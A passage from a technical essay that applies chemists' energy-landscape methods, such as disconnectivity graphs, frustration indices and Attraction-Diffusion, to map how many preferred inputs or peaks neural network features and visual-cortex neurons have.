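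Simulated relaxation therefore has two stages. According to Wales, the clusters that go straight to a funnel reach it within about 10⁹ units of time, but it takes about 10¹⁴ units for the trapped ones to escape and the two funnels to reach equilibrium. Basin-hopping removes the small barriers on the way down a funnel, but Doye and colleagues found that it lowers the barrier between the two funnels by only 0.68ε. Most of this barrier comes from the high-energy minima between the funnels, and basin-hopping doesn't change their energies.

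For a feature, the counterpart would be a strong response to a precise pattern and a slightly weaker response to a large, loose family of patterns. A feature might have an activation of 10 for a grid of dots at one exact spacing, about 9.5 for hundreds of kinds of fur, and no more than 6 for images between the two. If random noise looks more like fur than like a dot grid, nearly every search that starts from noise will end at a picture of fur. Because the searches would give similar results, a researcher would probably label the feature a fur detector without learning about the dots.

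A disconnectivity graph would show the second funnel only if some search had entered it. Researchers used physical insight to find the lowest minimum of the 38-atom cluster before any search program found it. For a feature, one could similarly add hand-drawn test patterns to the photographs used as starting points. It is unknown how common double funnels are in network features, because nobody appears to have demonstrated one.

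### Numbers to go with the tree

One way to compare features whose activations have different scales is to divide each barrier by the height of the peak it starts from. In the three-template example, the barrier between the two similar templates is 7 per cent of the peak height. The barrier from w₃ is 39 per cent of the height of w₃, and the barrier from w₁ to w₃ is 61 per cent of the height of w₁. These ratios stay the same if the activation and the penalty are multiplied by the same constant. They do depend on the choice of zero point, which in this example is the height of a blank image. For a real feature, one should measure the peak from the response to a stated reference image.

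Another useful number is the share of the total weight that belongs to each funnel. The weight can be the number of searches or the number of photographs that end in the funnel. It can also come from a temperature, as explained below. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number of funnels is

N_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two funnels with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. The result depends on which starting points supply the weight. For the same feature, nearly all random starts could lead to one funnel while photographs lead to several.

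Rylance, Johnston and colleagues (2006), in *Topographical complexity of multidimensional energy landscapes*, developed a similar measure for molecules. At each energy level, they compute −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the known minima and saddle points in each superbasin, then average the result over all levels. They compared two models of a small protein, one that folds easily and one that often gets stuck. The samples had 520 and 500 minima, too close to distinguish the models by count alone, but the average was 0.52 for the first model and 1.73 for the second. For the 38-atom cluster it was 2.50.

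Counting the minima in a funnel can overstate its size. Becker and Karplus expect groups with more minima to usually take up more space, but note that a small, rough region can also contain many. For images, a funnel could seem much larger than it is if thousands of its minima differ only slightly in a patch of texture.

### Dominance depends on temperature

Temperature provides a way to combine the height of a peak with its width. In the approximation that Ballard and colleagues use for training error, each minimum is treated as a smooth bowl. The weight of minimum i at temperature T is then proportional to

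exp(−Eᵢ/T) / √(μᵢ₁ μᵢ₂ … μᵢₙ)

where the μ values are the curvatures of the bowl in its n directions. A deep minimum gets more weight, and so does a broad one, because its curvatures are small. The weight approximates the share of time that a noisy search would spend near the minimum if it ran long enough to cross every barrier many times.

If two peaks are equally curved and have heights of 0.5 and 0.32, like w₁ and w₃ on their own, the curvatures cancel and the higher peak's share is 1/(1 + exp(−0.18/T)).

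| Temperature | Share of the higher peak | Effective number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.8% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.92 |
| 1 | 54% | 1.99 |

The same landscape has one dominant preferred input at T = 0.03 and two nearly equal ones at T = 1. A claim that a feature has a dominant input therefore needs to specify the temperature.

In many dimensions, a peak's width can easily matter more than its height. Suppose the lower peak is slightly broader, with curvatures 10 per cent smaller in 100 directions. This multiplies its weight by (1/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194, while at T = 0.1 the higher peak's extra height multiplies its weight by only 6. The lower peak then holds 97 per cent of the weight, and the higher one dominates only below T = 0.034. Similarly, Doye and colleagues report that in the 38-atom cluster, the icosahedral funnel is favoured above a temperature of about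 0.12, in units of ε divided by Boltzmann's constant, because it has so many low-energy minima.

For a ReLU network with the usual penalty, the curvatures cancel as well, so the formula depends only on the heights. But it counts a full bowl for every minimum, even when a neighbouring piece cuts off part of the bowl. At T = 0.1, only 79 per cent of the bowl around w₁ lies on w₁'s side of the border with w₂. The formula therefore gives near-duplicates too much weight, so it is better to remove them first.

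A feature has no physical temperature, so the researcher has to choose one, as Zhou and colleagues do with 1/β in their sampling method. It might be possible to find a natural temperature in the landscape itself. In *Defining and quantifying frustration in the energy landscape*, de Souza, Stevenson and colleagues (2017) compare very different materials by dividing each temperature by the material's melting temperature, which they estimate from a peak in the heat capacity.

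This does not work for a feature with two equally curved peaks. The heat capacity due to moves between them is always highest when T is about 0.42 times the difference in height, where the higher peak holds 92 per cent of the weight, so two nearly equal peaks would get the same score as two very unequal ones. It would be better to set the temperature from something outside the list of peaks, such as the spread of the feature's activations over ordinary photographs, and to report the shares at several temperatures.

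### The frustration index

A landscape is frustrated if low-energy minima compete with the lowest one and high barriers separate them from it. De Souza and colleagues measure this with the index

f(T) = Σ pᵢ (Pᵢ − E₀)/(Eᵢ − E₀)

Here f(T) denotes the index, not the activation. E₀ is the energy of the lowest minimum, Eᵢ the energy of another minimum i, Pᵢ the energy of the pass between them, and pᵢ the weight of minimum i at temperature T. The sum leaves out the lowest minimum. A minimum contributes a lot if it is nearly as deep as the lowest one but a high pass separates the two.

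For the two peaks in the table, the ratio is 0.305/0.18, or 1.69. The index is this ratio times the share of the lower peak, so the index is 0.24 at T = 0.1 and 0.77 at T = 1. It falls towards zero at low temperatures because the lowest minimum has nearly all the weight, even though escaping from the other minimum becomes harder. De Souza and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the total weight of all the minima except the lowest. Here there is only one other minimum, so the corrected index is 1.69 at every temperature.

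They report corrected values below 1 for clusters that easily reach their lowest minimum, between 1 and 50 for frustrated landscapes such as those of glasses, and above 100 for tightly jammed spheres. As printed, the formula cannot give a value below 1, because a pass is never lower than the minimum it leads from. The reported values would make sense if the numerator were Pᵢ − Eᵢ, the barrier from the other minimum. That change would lower the corrected index by exactly 1, to 0.69 in the example. Anyone who applies the index to features should state which version they use.

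Near-duplicates cause a bigger problem. For the two equally long templates that are 30° apart, the denominator is zero and the index is undefined. Shortening w₂ by 0.1 per cent makes the index 34. A feature with two almost identical templates would then fall in the same range as a glass, although the barrier between them is only 7 per cent of the peak height. The index also diverges for two equally strong facets that are truly different, so it does not distinguish them from near-duplicates. We should compute it after removing near-duplicates and report it with the relative barriers.

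If no passes are known, de Souza and colleagues suggest using the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, over the individual minima. The exponential of this entropy is the effective number of minima. For the three templates at T = 0.1, this number is 2.5 if we count each template separately and 1.3 if we first combine w₁ and w₂.

### How a tree can mislead

If a search misses the lowest pass, the barrier looks too high. For example, if the only path found from w₃ to the other templates runs through the blank image, at an energy of 0, the barrier from w₃ appears to be 0.32, the full depth of w₃, when it is really 0.125. De Souza and colleagues call this artificial frustration, and for many of their systems they ran extra searches for lower paths to remove it.

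Doye and colleagues judged whether they had found enough transition states by checking how often their searches found the same ones. Of the 25,403 searches they started for the 38-atom cluster, 21,515 converged, but to only 8,633 different transition states. Most must have been found more than once, which suggests that few low-energy ones were missing.

Missing a minimum removes a branch from the graph, and it can also make the barriers between other minima appear too high if the lowest path runs through the missing one. For the 38-atom cluster, Doye and colleagues checked how often new minima entered the list of the 200 lowest. After the first 3,000 minima, the next 1,000 added only 6 to that list, and the following 2,000 added 7. One could run the same check on a feature's strongest preferred inputs. The check cannot detect a funnel that the search never enters.

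In a cluster of 75 atoms, the best path that Doye and colleagues found between the two funnels crosses 65 transition states, and one minimum along it is only the 10,909th lowest in energy. A search that worked upwards from the lowest minima would probably have found only variants within one funnel. Doye and colleagues instead built a series of intermediate shapes by hand and searched around those. For a neural network feature, the intermediates could be blends of two preferred inputs, or photographs that contain elements of both.

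The search method can also make a landscape look like a funnel. If a program finds weak minima only by stepping away from a strong one, every weak minimum has a known connection to a stronger one. Doye and colleagues warn that this can give the upper part of a basin-hopping landscape a funnel shape regardless of its real shape, so they left out minima from which they had not started a search.

Grouping minima too readily also hides structure. The method described earlier, which moves from each minimum to lower neighbours until it reaches the bottom, ignores barrier heights. In the three-template example, it groups w₃ with its deeper neighbour w₁, although their patterns differ and the barrier between them is 39 per cent. It keeps w₁ and w₂ separate, despite their similar patterns, because neither is lower than the other.

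Even a correct tree doesn't show how much the images within one branch vary. For example, the whole ring of equally good images for the stripe feature is a single leaf, so a researcher who saw only the tree would conclude that one picture is enough to represent the feature. To avoid this, one can print several images from each branch that differ as much as possible while keeping the activation high.

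Other plots can fill some of the gaps. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025), in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, describe local optima networks, in which each dot is an optimum and larger dots mark optima with larger basins. They also describe plots of each optimum's quality against its distance from the best one, where a funnel appears as a trend. Projecting the landscape itself onto one or two axes is riskier. *Hidden complexity of free energy surfaces for peptide (protein) folding* (2004) warns that such projections tend to look smooth and can mask the full surface's complexity. Its disconnectivity graph for a protein fragment showed several low basins among the unfolded shapes. A two-dimensional map of a feature's preferred inputs could hide separate funnels in the same way.

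### Choosing a threshold

Nobody appears to have validated a threshold for any of these numbers on network features. The ranges for the frustration index come from atomic clusters, proteins, glasses and packed spheres, and de Souza and colleagues treat only order-of-magnitude differences as significant. There is also no established relative barrier above which people see two preferred inputs as different things.

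The same difficulty arises in cutting a tree into groups. Masuda and colleagues compare it to choosing the number of clusters in a dataset and call the choice "necessarily arbitrary". They also show that random data with the same number of variables and time points produces a branching tree. Only two of the five minima in the brain recordings passed their significance test. For a feature, the comparison with randomly weighted networks proposed earlier could serve the same purpose as this test.

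A direct test would be to build networks whose features combine a chosen number of templates, run the full search, and see which thresholds recover that number. A second test could ask people to sort the resulting images into kinds and compare their groups with the branches. Until someone does this, it is most useful to check whether a result holds for a range of thresholds. In the three-template example, any minimum barrier between 0.034 and 0.124 leaves two branches. Below that range there are three, and above it only one.

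## Basin maps of networks that model images

In 2018, Hill and colleagues drew disconnectivity graphs whose leaves are images. Their work is the closest precedent for mapping a feature, but they mapped the energy of a whole network. They trained each network to assign low energy to realistic images of one kind, such as handwritten digits, so its minima should look like typical images of that kind, whereas the minima of a classifier's feature are whatever inputs activate that feature.

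The energy has the same formula we used earlier for features of ReLU networks, with the network's single output score in place of the activation. Hill and colleagues compare their work with activation maximization, which they describe as a search for the peaks of a probability distribution defined by a unit's response. They say earlier work of this kind had found only a few minima and had not examined how the basins relate to one another.

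### Attraction-Diffusion

Suppose that two descents have ended at different minima, a and b. Attraction-Diffusion tests whether they belong to the same large basin:

1. Add a pull towards b to the energy, which gives E(x)/T + α|x − b|.
2. Start at a and take small random steps that favour low values of this sum.
3. If the walk comes within a set distance of b, put a and b in the same group.
4. If the walk makes no progress towards b for a set number of steps, stop.
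5. Repeat the test from b towards a. One success in either direction is enough.

Because the distance is not squared, the pull has the same strength α everywhere. The steps have to be small, or the walk could jump over a barrier. Random walks of this kind tend to get stuck in one basin. This is usually a problem, but the test relies on it, because a walk that stays in its basin despite the pull shows that the basin is stable.

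To map a landscape, the program descends from a new starting point and runs the test between the resulting minimum and the lowest known minimum of each group. If no walk succeeds, the new minimum starts a new group. Otherwise, it joins the group it reached over the lowest barrier. With nine groups, a new minimum needs at most 18 walks, however many minima the groups contain, so the program never has to list every minimum. In these experiments, one walk took about as long as one descent, and the main basins appeared within the first 100 descents. Like any search from random starts, this method can miss a basin that few starting points lead to.

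### What sets the resolution

With no pull, every stable minimum is a group of its own. With a very strong pull, every walk reaches its target and there is only one group. We can work out what happens in between for the feature that responds to the better match of two templates. Let D be half the distance between the templates. On the way from one template to the pass, the energy is that of a simple bowl, so the climb that remains once the pull is switched on is

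(D − αT)²/(2T)

as long as αT is less than D, and zero otherwise. A walk manages a climb of c with a chance of roughly e^(−c) per attempt. At T = 0.005, the remaining climbs are:

| Pull α | Templates 30° apart | Templates 90° apart | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 50 | Separate, unless the walk is very long |
| 20 | 2.5 | 37 | The 30° pair merges |
| 60 | 0 | 17 | The 30° pair merges |
| 160 | 0 | 0 | Both pairs merge |

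Any pull between about 20 and 60 merges the near-duplicates and keeps the perpendicular templates apart, because a climb of 17 succeeds about once in 16 million attempts. These figures apply to images of a few pixels. With many pixels, random steps in the other directions move the walk off the line between the templates. Part of the pull is then used to bring it back, so α has to be larger.

The groups depend on the widths of the barriers as well as their heights. If the energy rises evenly by h over a distance w, a pull of strength α leaves a climb of h/T − αw, so a wide barrier disappears at a weaker pull than a narrow one of the same height. The groups can therefore differ from those we would get by cutting a disconnectivity graph at a fixed energy.

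The temperature T must be low enough for a walk without a pull to stay in its basin. To tune T and α, Hill and colleagues suggest taking two minima that probably belong to separate basins and making a slightly altered copy of each. The researcher then adjusts both settings until walks succeed between each minimum and its copy but not between the two originals. This is practical, but the finished map is not evidence that those two minima are separate, because the researcher chose the settings to separate them.

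One advantage for features is that the activation's scale matters less, because only the ratio E/T enters the test. Doubling the activation, the penalty and T together leaves the groups unchanged. The pull, however, depends on the units of distance, so a value of α from one search space can't be carried over to another. Values of α were close to 1 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, but 230, 300 and 2,650 in three of the runs on generator codes. The method also needs no second derivatives, so it suits ReLU networks.

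### A check against a known landscape

Hill and colleagues first tried the method on a spin glass, a model magnet with 100 units that each point up or down. A random interaction between each pair of units favors pointing either the same way or opposite ways, and these interactions conflict, which creates many minima. Flipping all 100 units leaves the energy unchanged, so every minimum has a mirror image at the same energy.

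An established method, which penalizes a random walk for returning to places it has already visited, provided a reference list for comparison. It took 500 million steps and recorded the 500 lowest minima. Attraction-Diffusion, with 5,000 descents, found 58 basins. For 44 of them, the lowest minimum was on the reference list. The other 14 were stable basins whose energies were too high for the list. The two methods' trees had nearly the same structure, with a few branches joining in a different order near the top.

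The reference barriers were slightly lower in most cases, because paths between basins have more intermediate minima to pass through when there are 500 minima than when there are 58. The map was also incomplete, since some of the weaker basins appeared without their mirror images. The test shows that the method can recover the main structure of a rugged landscape, although the space of 100 binary variables is much smaller than the pixel space of a photograph.

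### Four handwritten digits

The first map of images came from a small network trained on about 500 examples each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each image had 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 dimensions, and each pixel had one of eight grey levels. The random walk changed one pixel at a time. After 500 descents, the program merged any groups whose lowest minima could reach each other. It then ran 2,000 more descents, which produced no new groups.

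The map contained nine groups. The digits 0 and 3 had one each, 1 had two (one for each direction of tilt), and 2 had three. The other two were stable but didn't look like digits. In the tree, the left-tilted 1 joined the 3 at low energy, the right-tilted 1 joined the versions of 2, and the 0 joined the rest at higher energy. Within a group, low-energy images were well-formed, while high-energy ones were often noisy or distorted.

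A network can split one human category into several basins, and it can have stable minima that match no category. A single picture of "the" preferred input would hide structure such as the split of the digit 1 by tilt. The walks also found much lower paths between minima than straight lines did. One pair of minima was far apart in pixel distance and had a barrier on the straight line between them, but the walk joined them with almost no barrier.

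### Accidental minima

Hill and colleagues explain the unrealistic minima, including those in the two groups that were not digits, as accidents in regions that training never reached. During training, the program lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the network currently favours by mistake. To find these mistaken images quickly, it starts its searches from real images or from the results of earlier searches, so it corrects the energy only near real images.

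Starting from better points reduced the number of bad minima. A generator, trained together with the energy network, turned pairs of numbers into digit-like images, and each descent started from one of these images. All but one of the resulting groups were recognizable digits, and the tree looked much the same as before.

Better starting points did not help with textures. They trained a pair of networks on small patches from photographs of spots and stripes. The images within each group looked alike, but in pixel space all the groups joined a single main branch, so the tree did not separate spots from stripes. When the walks moved through the generator's four-number codes instead, the minima looked almost the same but the tree changed. A set of stripe groups formed one branch, and several spot groups formed another that also included one odd stripe image. The remaining groups, mostly spots,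 joined higher up.

According to Hill and colleagues, walks in pixel space took shortcuts through accidental low-energy regions that the generator cannot produce. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A generator can raise barriers by itself, so we would expect some extra separation even if the shortcuts were not accidents of training. Vrabel and colleagues also found easy paths between unlike images in classifiers, which are trained differently. A pixel-space map of a classifier's feature could therefore be as uninformative as the first texture map, for reasons that better training of the energy would not remove.

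### Larger images in a generator's codes

Searching over codes made larger images practical. For all ten digits at 64 by 64 pixels, each code had only eight numbers, and the search ran 500 initial descents and then 5,000 more. Every digit had at least one well-separated branch, and versions of the same digit generally joined at low energy. Paths from a variant of the elastic band stayed close to the straight line between two codes, while Attraction-Diffusion found different paths with significantly lower energy. An Attraction-Diffusion walk could supply the starting path for an elastic band to refine.

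Another network was trained on patches from a photograph of ivy, with 1,000 at each of four scales. The closest patches, mostly plain areas of colour, formed a few strong basins. Most of the basins came from the next scale, where single leaves and edges are easy to tell apart. At the two widest scales the patches were texture, and each scale formed one large region with little structure inside it. Hill and colleagues had conjectured that stable basins form where people can see differences between images. The ivy map is consistent with this, although they judged by eye what people can distinguish and did not test viewers.

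The tree for cat faces had a single branch and low barriers everywhere. One cat face can change smoothly into another by shifting its colour and proportions, whereas a 0 cannot become a 1 without passing through shapes that are neither. Attraction-Diffusion still sorted the faces into consistent groups. In many of these groups, most members had a higher energy than the pass at which the group joined its neighbour, so the group would hardly be visible on a disconnectivity graph. Hill and colleagues therefore prefer to define groups by stability rather than barrier height. For a feature with a similar landscape, the tree would suggest one preferred input with variants, and the groups would show what the variants are. Whether to call that one facet or several would still depend on the choice of α.

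### Training away the accidents

The following year, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, traced the unrealistic minima to the amount of noise in training. To sample images from an energy, the usual program repeats the step

x ← x − (ε²/2) ∇E(x) + ε · noise

for a fixed number of steps. When they let earlier models run for much longer than this, realistic images turned into garish, oversaturated ones with far lower energy than any photograph. The realistic samples had only been passing through on the way down.

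This can happen because training adjusts the slope of the energy. If the noise is weak, the slope settles at whatever value carries a random image to a realistic one in the allotted steps, along a nearly straight path. The energy further downhill is never tested during training. Nijkamp and colleagues used enough noise that the slope had to balance it, ran 500 steps for every update of the network, and continued from a store of 10,000 earlier samples instead of starting afresh. Only a narrow range of noise levels worked, with ε around 0.015 for 32 by 32 images with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Images stayed realistic during long walks on the resulting energies.

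They could then map a network trained on photographs of flowers directly in image space, without a generator. The basins grouped visually similar flowers together. They show the groups only as pictures and do not compare them with the species labels, so it is hard to say how well the basins match any independent classification. Mitch Hill's dissertation, *Learning and Mapping Energy Functions of High-Dimensional Image Data*, treats such maps as a way to cluster images without labels.

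This remedy is not available for a feature of an existing classifier, because retraining the network to remove the feature's unrealistic minima would produce a different feature. Classifier training also has no step that searches for unrealistic images with a high activation and lowers that activation. Only the penalty R(x) can change. A well-trained image energy could provide this penalty, much as the diffusion model does in the sampling method of Zhou and colleagues.

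### Basins in diffusion models

Diffusion models now provide image energies of much higher quality. They learn the gradient of the log probability of an image, so a program can descend the corresponding energy. *A Morse-Bott Framework for Blind Inverse Problems* (2025) does this with pretrained models of faces, animals and general photographs. The descents ended at images that looked like cleaned-up versions of the starting image. The relative distance travelled was under 10 per cent, even when descent started from pure noise.

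If nearly every starting image has a resting point close by, a list of minima would be endless. The minima may form continuous curves or surfaces instead of separate points, as they can in a Morse–Bott function, where the energy curves upward only in directions that leave the curve or surface. The 2025 study finds this a suitable approximation for the energies it examined. The ring of equally good images for the stripe feature is a small example. Counting minima makes no sense on such a landscape, but a walk can still test whether two images lie in the same stable region.

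Other studies measure the basin around a single image. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) looks for signs that a model is starting to memorize its training images, using the total curvature of the energy at an image and the size of the neighbourhood from which denoising leads back to that image. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) also measures basin volumes and curvatures, treating diffusion models as a form of memory. A feature's basins could be measured in a similar way, with little computation, by adding increasing amounts of noise to a preferred input and recording how often descent returns to it. This would show how much change each preferred input tolerates, but not what separates it from the others.

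Two further methods, *EnergyMap* and *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, use learned energies to measure distances between images. Both look for paths that stay in low-energy regions. The length of such a path measures how much an image has to change along the way, not how high the pass is.

### Why maps of the training loss do not help

Most applications of chemists' methods to neural networks have mapped the training loss, with the weights as coordinates. Ballard and colleagues studied networks that predict which of four shapes a cluster of three atoms will settle into. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to list nearly all the minima and passes for networks that learn whether two binary inputs differ. In both studies, larger networks had more minima. Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into machine learning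 models from chemical physics*, review this work and put the practical limit at perhaps 10,000 variables. A CaffeNet image has about 15 times as many, but a generator code of 4,096 numbers is within the limit. Newer tools such as *Landscaper* (2026) rank the basins of a loss surface by persistence, the difference in height between a minimum and the pass where its basin merges with another.

Each point on a loss surface is a network, not an image, so these maps do not show which input would activate a given unit most. In *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Niroomand and Wales (2023) explain that swapping hidden units, or flipping the signs of their weights, leaves a network's predictions unchanged. With six hidden units in one layer, this gives at least 6! × 2⁶, or 46,080, equivalent sets of weights. These sets are different points on the loss surface, but each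 output has the same response landscape for all of them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) attributes the wide, connected valleys of loss surfaces to symmetries of this kind. An image has no such symmetries, so connected valleys in the loss are no reason to expect connected basins in a feature's response landscape.

Loss maps can still reveal something about a network's inputs. In a network that detects credit card fraud, Niroomand and Wales found three weights that were nearly constant across all the minima in the lowest group, and all three belonged to one input. The network's score for separating fraud from ordinary payments, where 0.5 is chance, fell from about 0.95 to 0.76 when they shuffled these weights, but only to about 0.9 when they shuffled three random weights. This identifies an input that matters, but not which of its values the network responds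 to.

Dicks, Graff and colleagues (2024), in *A physics-inspired approach to the understanding of molecular representations and models*, come closer to mapping a feature. They keep the trained model fixed and treat its prediction as the energy and the description of a molecule as the coordinates. From this surface they derive a measure, similar to the frustration index, that predicts the model's errors and locates places where a small change in the molecule causes a large change in the prediction. They map the output of a chemistry model, but the same calculation would work on a hidden unit.

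## How many peaks units and neurons have

*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) has come closest to mapping the response landscapes of single units. Wang and Ponce used the same image generator to study neurons in monkeys and units in an image classifier. They looked for separate peaks by tracing level sets, the sets of images that produce equal responses. Their results suggest that many units have more than one peak, though they did not count the peaks of any unit.

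### Contour maps of neurons

Wang and Ponce recorded from three areas of the macaque visual cortex. V1 is the first area to receive visual signals, V4 is an intermediate one, and many neurons in the inferotemporal cortex respond to complex shapes and objects. At each recording site, which picked up one neuron or a small cluster, they proceeded as follows:

1. Show the monkey images from a generator with codes of 4,096 numbers, and use the firing rate to steer an evolutionary search towards images that raise it.
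2. Find the three directions in which the codes varied most during the search, and place a hemisphere of codes in the space they span, passing through the peak.
3. Turn a regular grid of points on the hemisphere into images, show them, and record the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after each image appears.
4. Fit a smooth surface to the responses and draw its contours at 21 evenly spaced heights between the lowest and highest response.

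All codes on the hemisphere have the same length, because changing the length mostly changes the contrast of the image. The procedure gave 90 maps, each with two coordinates and the response as the height. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022), an earlier report on such maps, reported smooth, bell-shaped hills around the preferred images in all three areas.

### What a break in a contour reveals

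A contour on a two-dimensional map is either a closed loop or a line with both ends on the edge of the map. As the height falls, contours can stretch and bend, but their number and type change only when the height passes a peak, a pass or the bottom of a pit, or when a contour touches the edge. This follows from Morse theory, the branch of mathematics that relates level sets to peaks and passes.

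For example, a map might have two hills with peak responses of 10 and 8, a pass at 5 between them and a lowest response of 0. The 21 levels are then 0.5 apart. From the top down to 8.5, the contour is a single loop around the higher hill. A second loop appears just below 8, and the two loops merge at 5. Wang and Ponce go down from the top and score each map by the last level at which the contour is still a single loop. Here that level is 8.5, the 18th of 21 counting up from 0. A single steep hill whose contours stay clear of the edge down to a response of 3.5 would score 8.

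A single broad hill that reaches the edge of the map at a response of 8 also scores 18, so the index alone doesn't distinguish a second peak from a wide one. The type of contour does, because a second peak adds a loop, while a hill that runs off the edge turns its loop into a line. A crater in the top of a hill also adds a loop, inside the first, so one has to check which side of the new loop is uphill.

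Counting the separate regions above each height gives the merge tree of the map, with the heights rounded to 21 levels. The spacing between levels also acts as a minimum barrier, because a bump that rises above its surroundings by less than a twentieth of the full range can fall between two levels and not be counted.

### Sharper peaks in later areas

The index fell from V1 to V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, with a rank correlation of −0.565 between the index and position in that order. Maps from the inferotemporal cortex more often showed one narrow, isolated hill, while those from V1 more often showed an irregular highland with several summits. The correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank, so individual sites within an area differ widely.

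Random variation in firing could create false peaks. Wang and Ponce smoothed each map by an amount based on how much the responses varied between showings, but smoothing can also erase small peaks. A network provides a more convincing check because its units give the same response every time. They repeated the experiment on 38,012 units from ten layers of a classifier and found a correlation of −0.589 between the index and depth. The degrees of freedom they report imply that this figure covers about 9,500 maps. Random variation in firing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend in the cortex.

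We still can't tell from these maps how many peaks a neuron has, because each map covers only two of 4,096 dimensions. Peaks elsewhere do not appear on the map, and two peaks that do appear may be joined by a route outside it. For example, the stripe feature described earlier has a ring of equally good images, including u and −u. A flat slice through u and −u that misses the rest of the ring shows two separate peaks. The number of peaks on a slice can therefore be higher or lower than the number in the full space.

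*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* arranges about 200,000 rendered images by their similarity to the images that activate a V4 neuron most and least, and maps the average predicted response in each small region. These coordinates can hide peaks in another way. Two images can be equally similar to the most activating images and still be unlike each other, so several peaks may fall in the same region of the map.

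Contours also show which changes to an image don't change the response. For one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the search found a reddish-pink round object. The contour at 80 per cent of the maximum response formed a loop around this image. Along the loop, the object changed through a circle of hues while its shape stayed about the same. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also activated the site strongly. Wang and Ponce add that most contours correspond to changes that are hard to describe.

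### Local and global searches

A network allows many more measurements than a monkey does, so Wang and Ponce could leave the two-dimensional slices and search the full space of codes. They used a ResNet-50 classifier that its developers had trained to resist adversarial examples. For each unit, they first found a preferred image I\* and then searched for codes z that minimize

|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), I\*)

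The first term keeps the activation close to a chosen level c. D measures how different two images look, based on the activations of another network. The search moves as far from I\* as it can when β = −5 and stays as close as it can when β = 5. A local search starts at I\*, and a global one starts from a random code. There were 792,000 searches in all, 40 for each combination of condition (5), activation level (11) and unit (60 in each of six layers).

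If the level set is in one piece, a local search that moves away from I\* should get as far as a global one. If there are several pieces, the local search should stay on the piece around I\*, while a global search may end on another piece much further away. In every layer, the global searches ended further from I\* on average. The ratio of global to local distance was 1.53 in one middle layer, 1.62 in another, and larger in later layers. Wang and Ponce concluded that the level sets are generally disconnected, and that the units have peaks in several places with no ridge between them. They described the peaks of units in the middle layers as better connected, by "mountain ridges", although the ratios there were still well above 1.

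They also compared the furthest and nearest images that local searches found at the same activation level. If the landscape near a peak is a smooth bowl turned upside down, with curvature μ in some direction, the activation drops by h at a distance of

√(2h/μ)

The ratio of the longest to the shortest distance is therefore the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. In the layer before the output, the distance ratio averaged 1.77, so the steepest direction is only about three times as curved as the flattest. Peaks this late in the network are nearly round, and almost any visible change to the image lowers the activation at a similar rate. Middle units had much larger ratios, so their peaks are elongated, and in some directions the image can change a lot before the activation falls.

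### A local search can stop too early

Wang and Ponce say their conclusion assumes that a gradient-based search can explore every point of a connected level set. This need not be true, because a search that tries to get further from its starting point will stop wherever every available step brings it closer.

A narrow ridge could run 4 units east from I\*, 1 unit north, 4 units back west and then 5.5 units north. A local search follows it to the corner at the end of the 1-unit northward step, 4.1 units from I\*, and stops there because the ridge turns back. A global search that starts near the far end of the ridge finishes 6.5 units from I\*. The ratio of the two distances is about 1.6, the same as in the middle layers, even though the ridge is continuous.

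This problem could also produce the trend across layers. If local searches stop sooner for late units, the ratio of global to local distance goes up, and the ratio of furthest to nearest distance goes down, which makes the peaks look rounder than they are. There is some reason to suspect this, because in the later monkey experiments described below, searches took about 22 rounds of images to make 80 per cent of their gain in the inferotemporal cortex, but only about 10 in V1. Nobody has shown the same for local searches on network units.

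The method can also err in the opposite direction, by making separate pieces of the level set look connected. The formula adds the two terms, so a search can increase the distance by allowing some error in the activation. It may therefore cross a shallow pass slightly below c and reach a separate piece.

Running an elastic band between the end points of a local and a global search would be a more direct test. If the activation stays at or above c along the band, the two images lie in the same region of high activation and the local search failed to cross it. If bands started from several different paths all dip well below c, the case for separate peaks is much stronger.

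### Separate in codes, connected in pixels

The result seems to contradict the work on classifiers described earlier, where researchers found easy paths between almost any two images of a class. The experiments differ in several ways:

| Study | Quantity tested | Search space | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vrabel and colleagues | Loss for a class | Pixels | Build a path between two images | Connected |
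| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Confidence in a class | Pixels | Move towards another image while confidence stays high | Connected |
| Wang and Ponce | Activation of one unit | Generator codes | Compare the reach of local and global searches | Separate pieces |

The type of network is probably not the reason for the disagreement, because Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They altered each of about 1,000 photographs in five ways, using the method that made a goose look like a terrier. The network's confidence in the original class averaged 0.93 along the straight lines from the photographs to their altered versions, compared with 0.88 at the photographs themselves. They describe the high-confidence region around a photograph as star-shaped, with a straight arm towards almost any other image.

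These regions are also wider in the adversarially trained network. The average confidence within the triangles formed by a photograph and two of its altered versions was 0.83, compared with 0.56 in an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained vision transformer had lower values, 0.73 along the lines and 0.59 in the triangles, but its starting confidence was also lower, at 0.76.

Both findings can be correct. A path through the 150,528 colour values of a ResNet-50 input can include images with faint patterns that the generator cannot produce, so two peaks that are isolated among generated images may be connected among all images. A path with a low class loss can also cross a deep valley in a unit's activation, as in the earlier example with peaks at 30 and a pass at 15.

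A checked path is stronger evidence than a failed search. The path shows that two images are connected, at least at the resolution of the check, while a search that fails to reach an image leaves the question open. To settle it, one could take pairs of distant images from Wang and Ponce's searches and look for paths of constant activation, first through the codes and then through the pixels. Finding a path only in pixels would confirm both results, while finding one in codes would show that the peaks were never separate.

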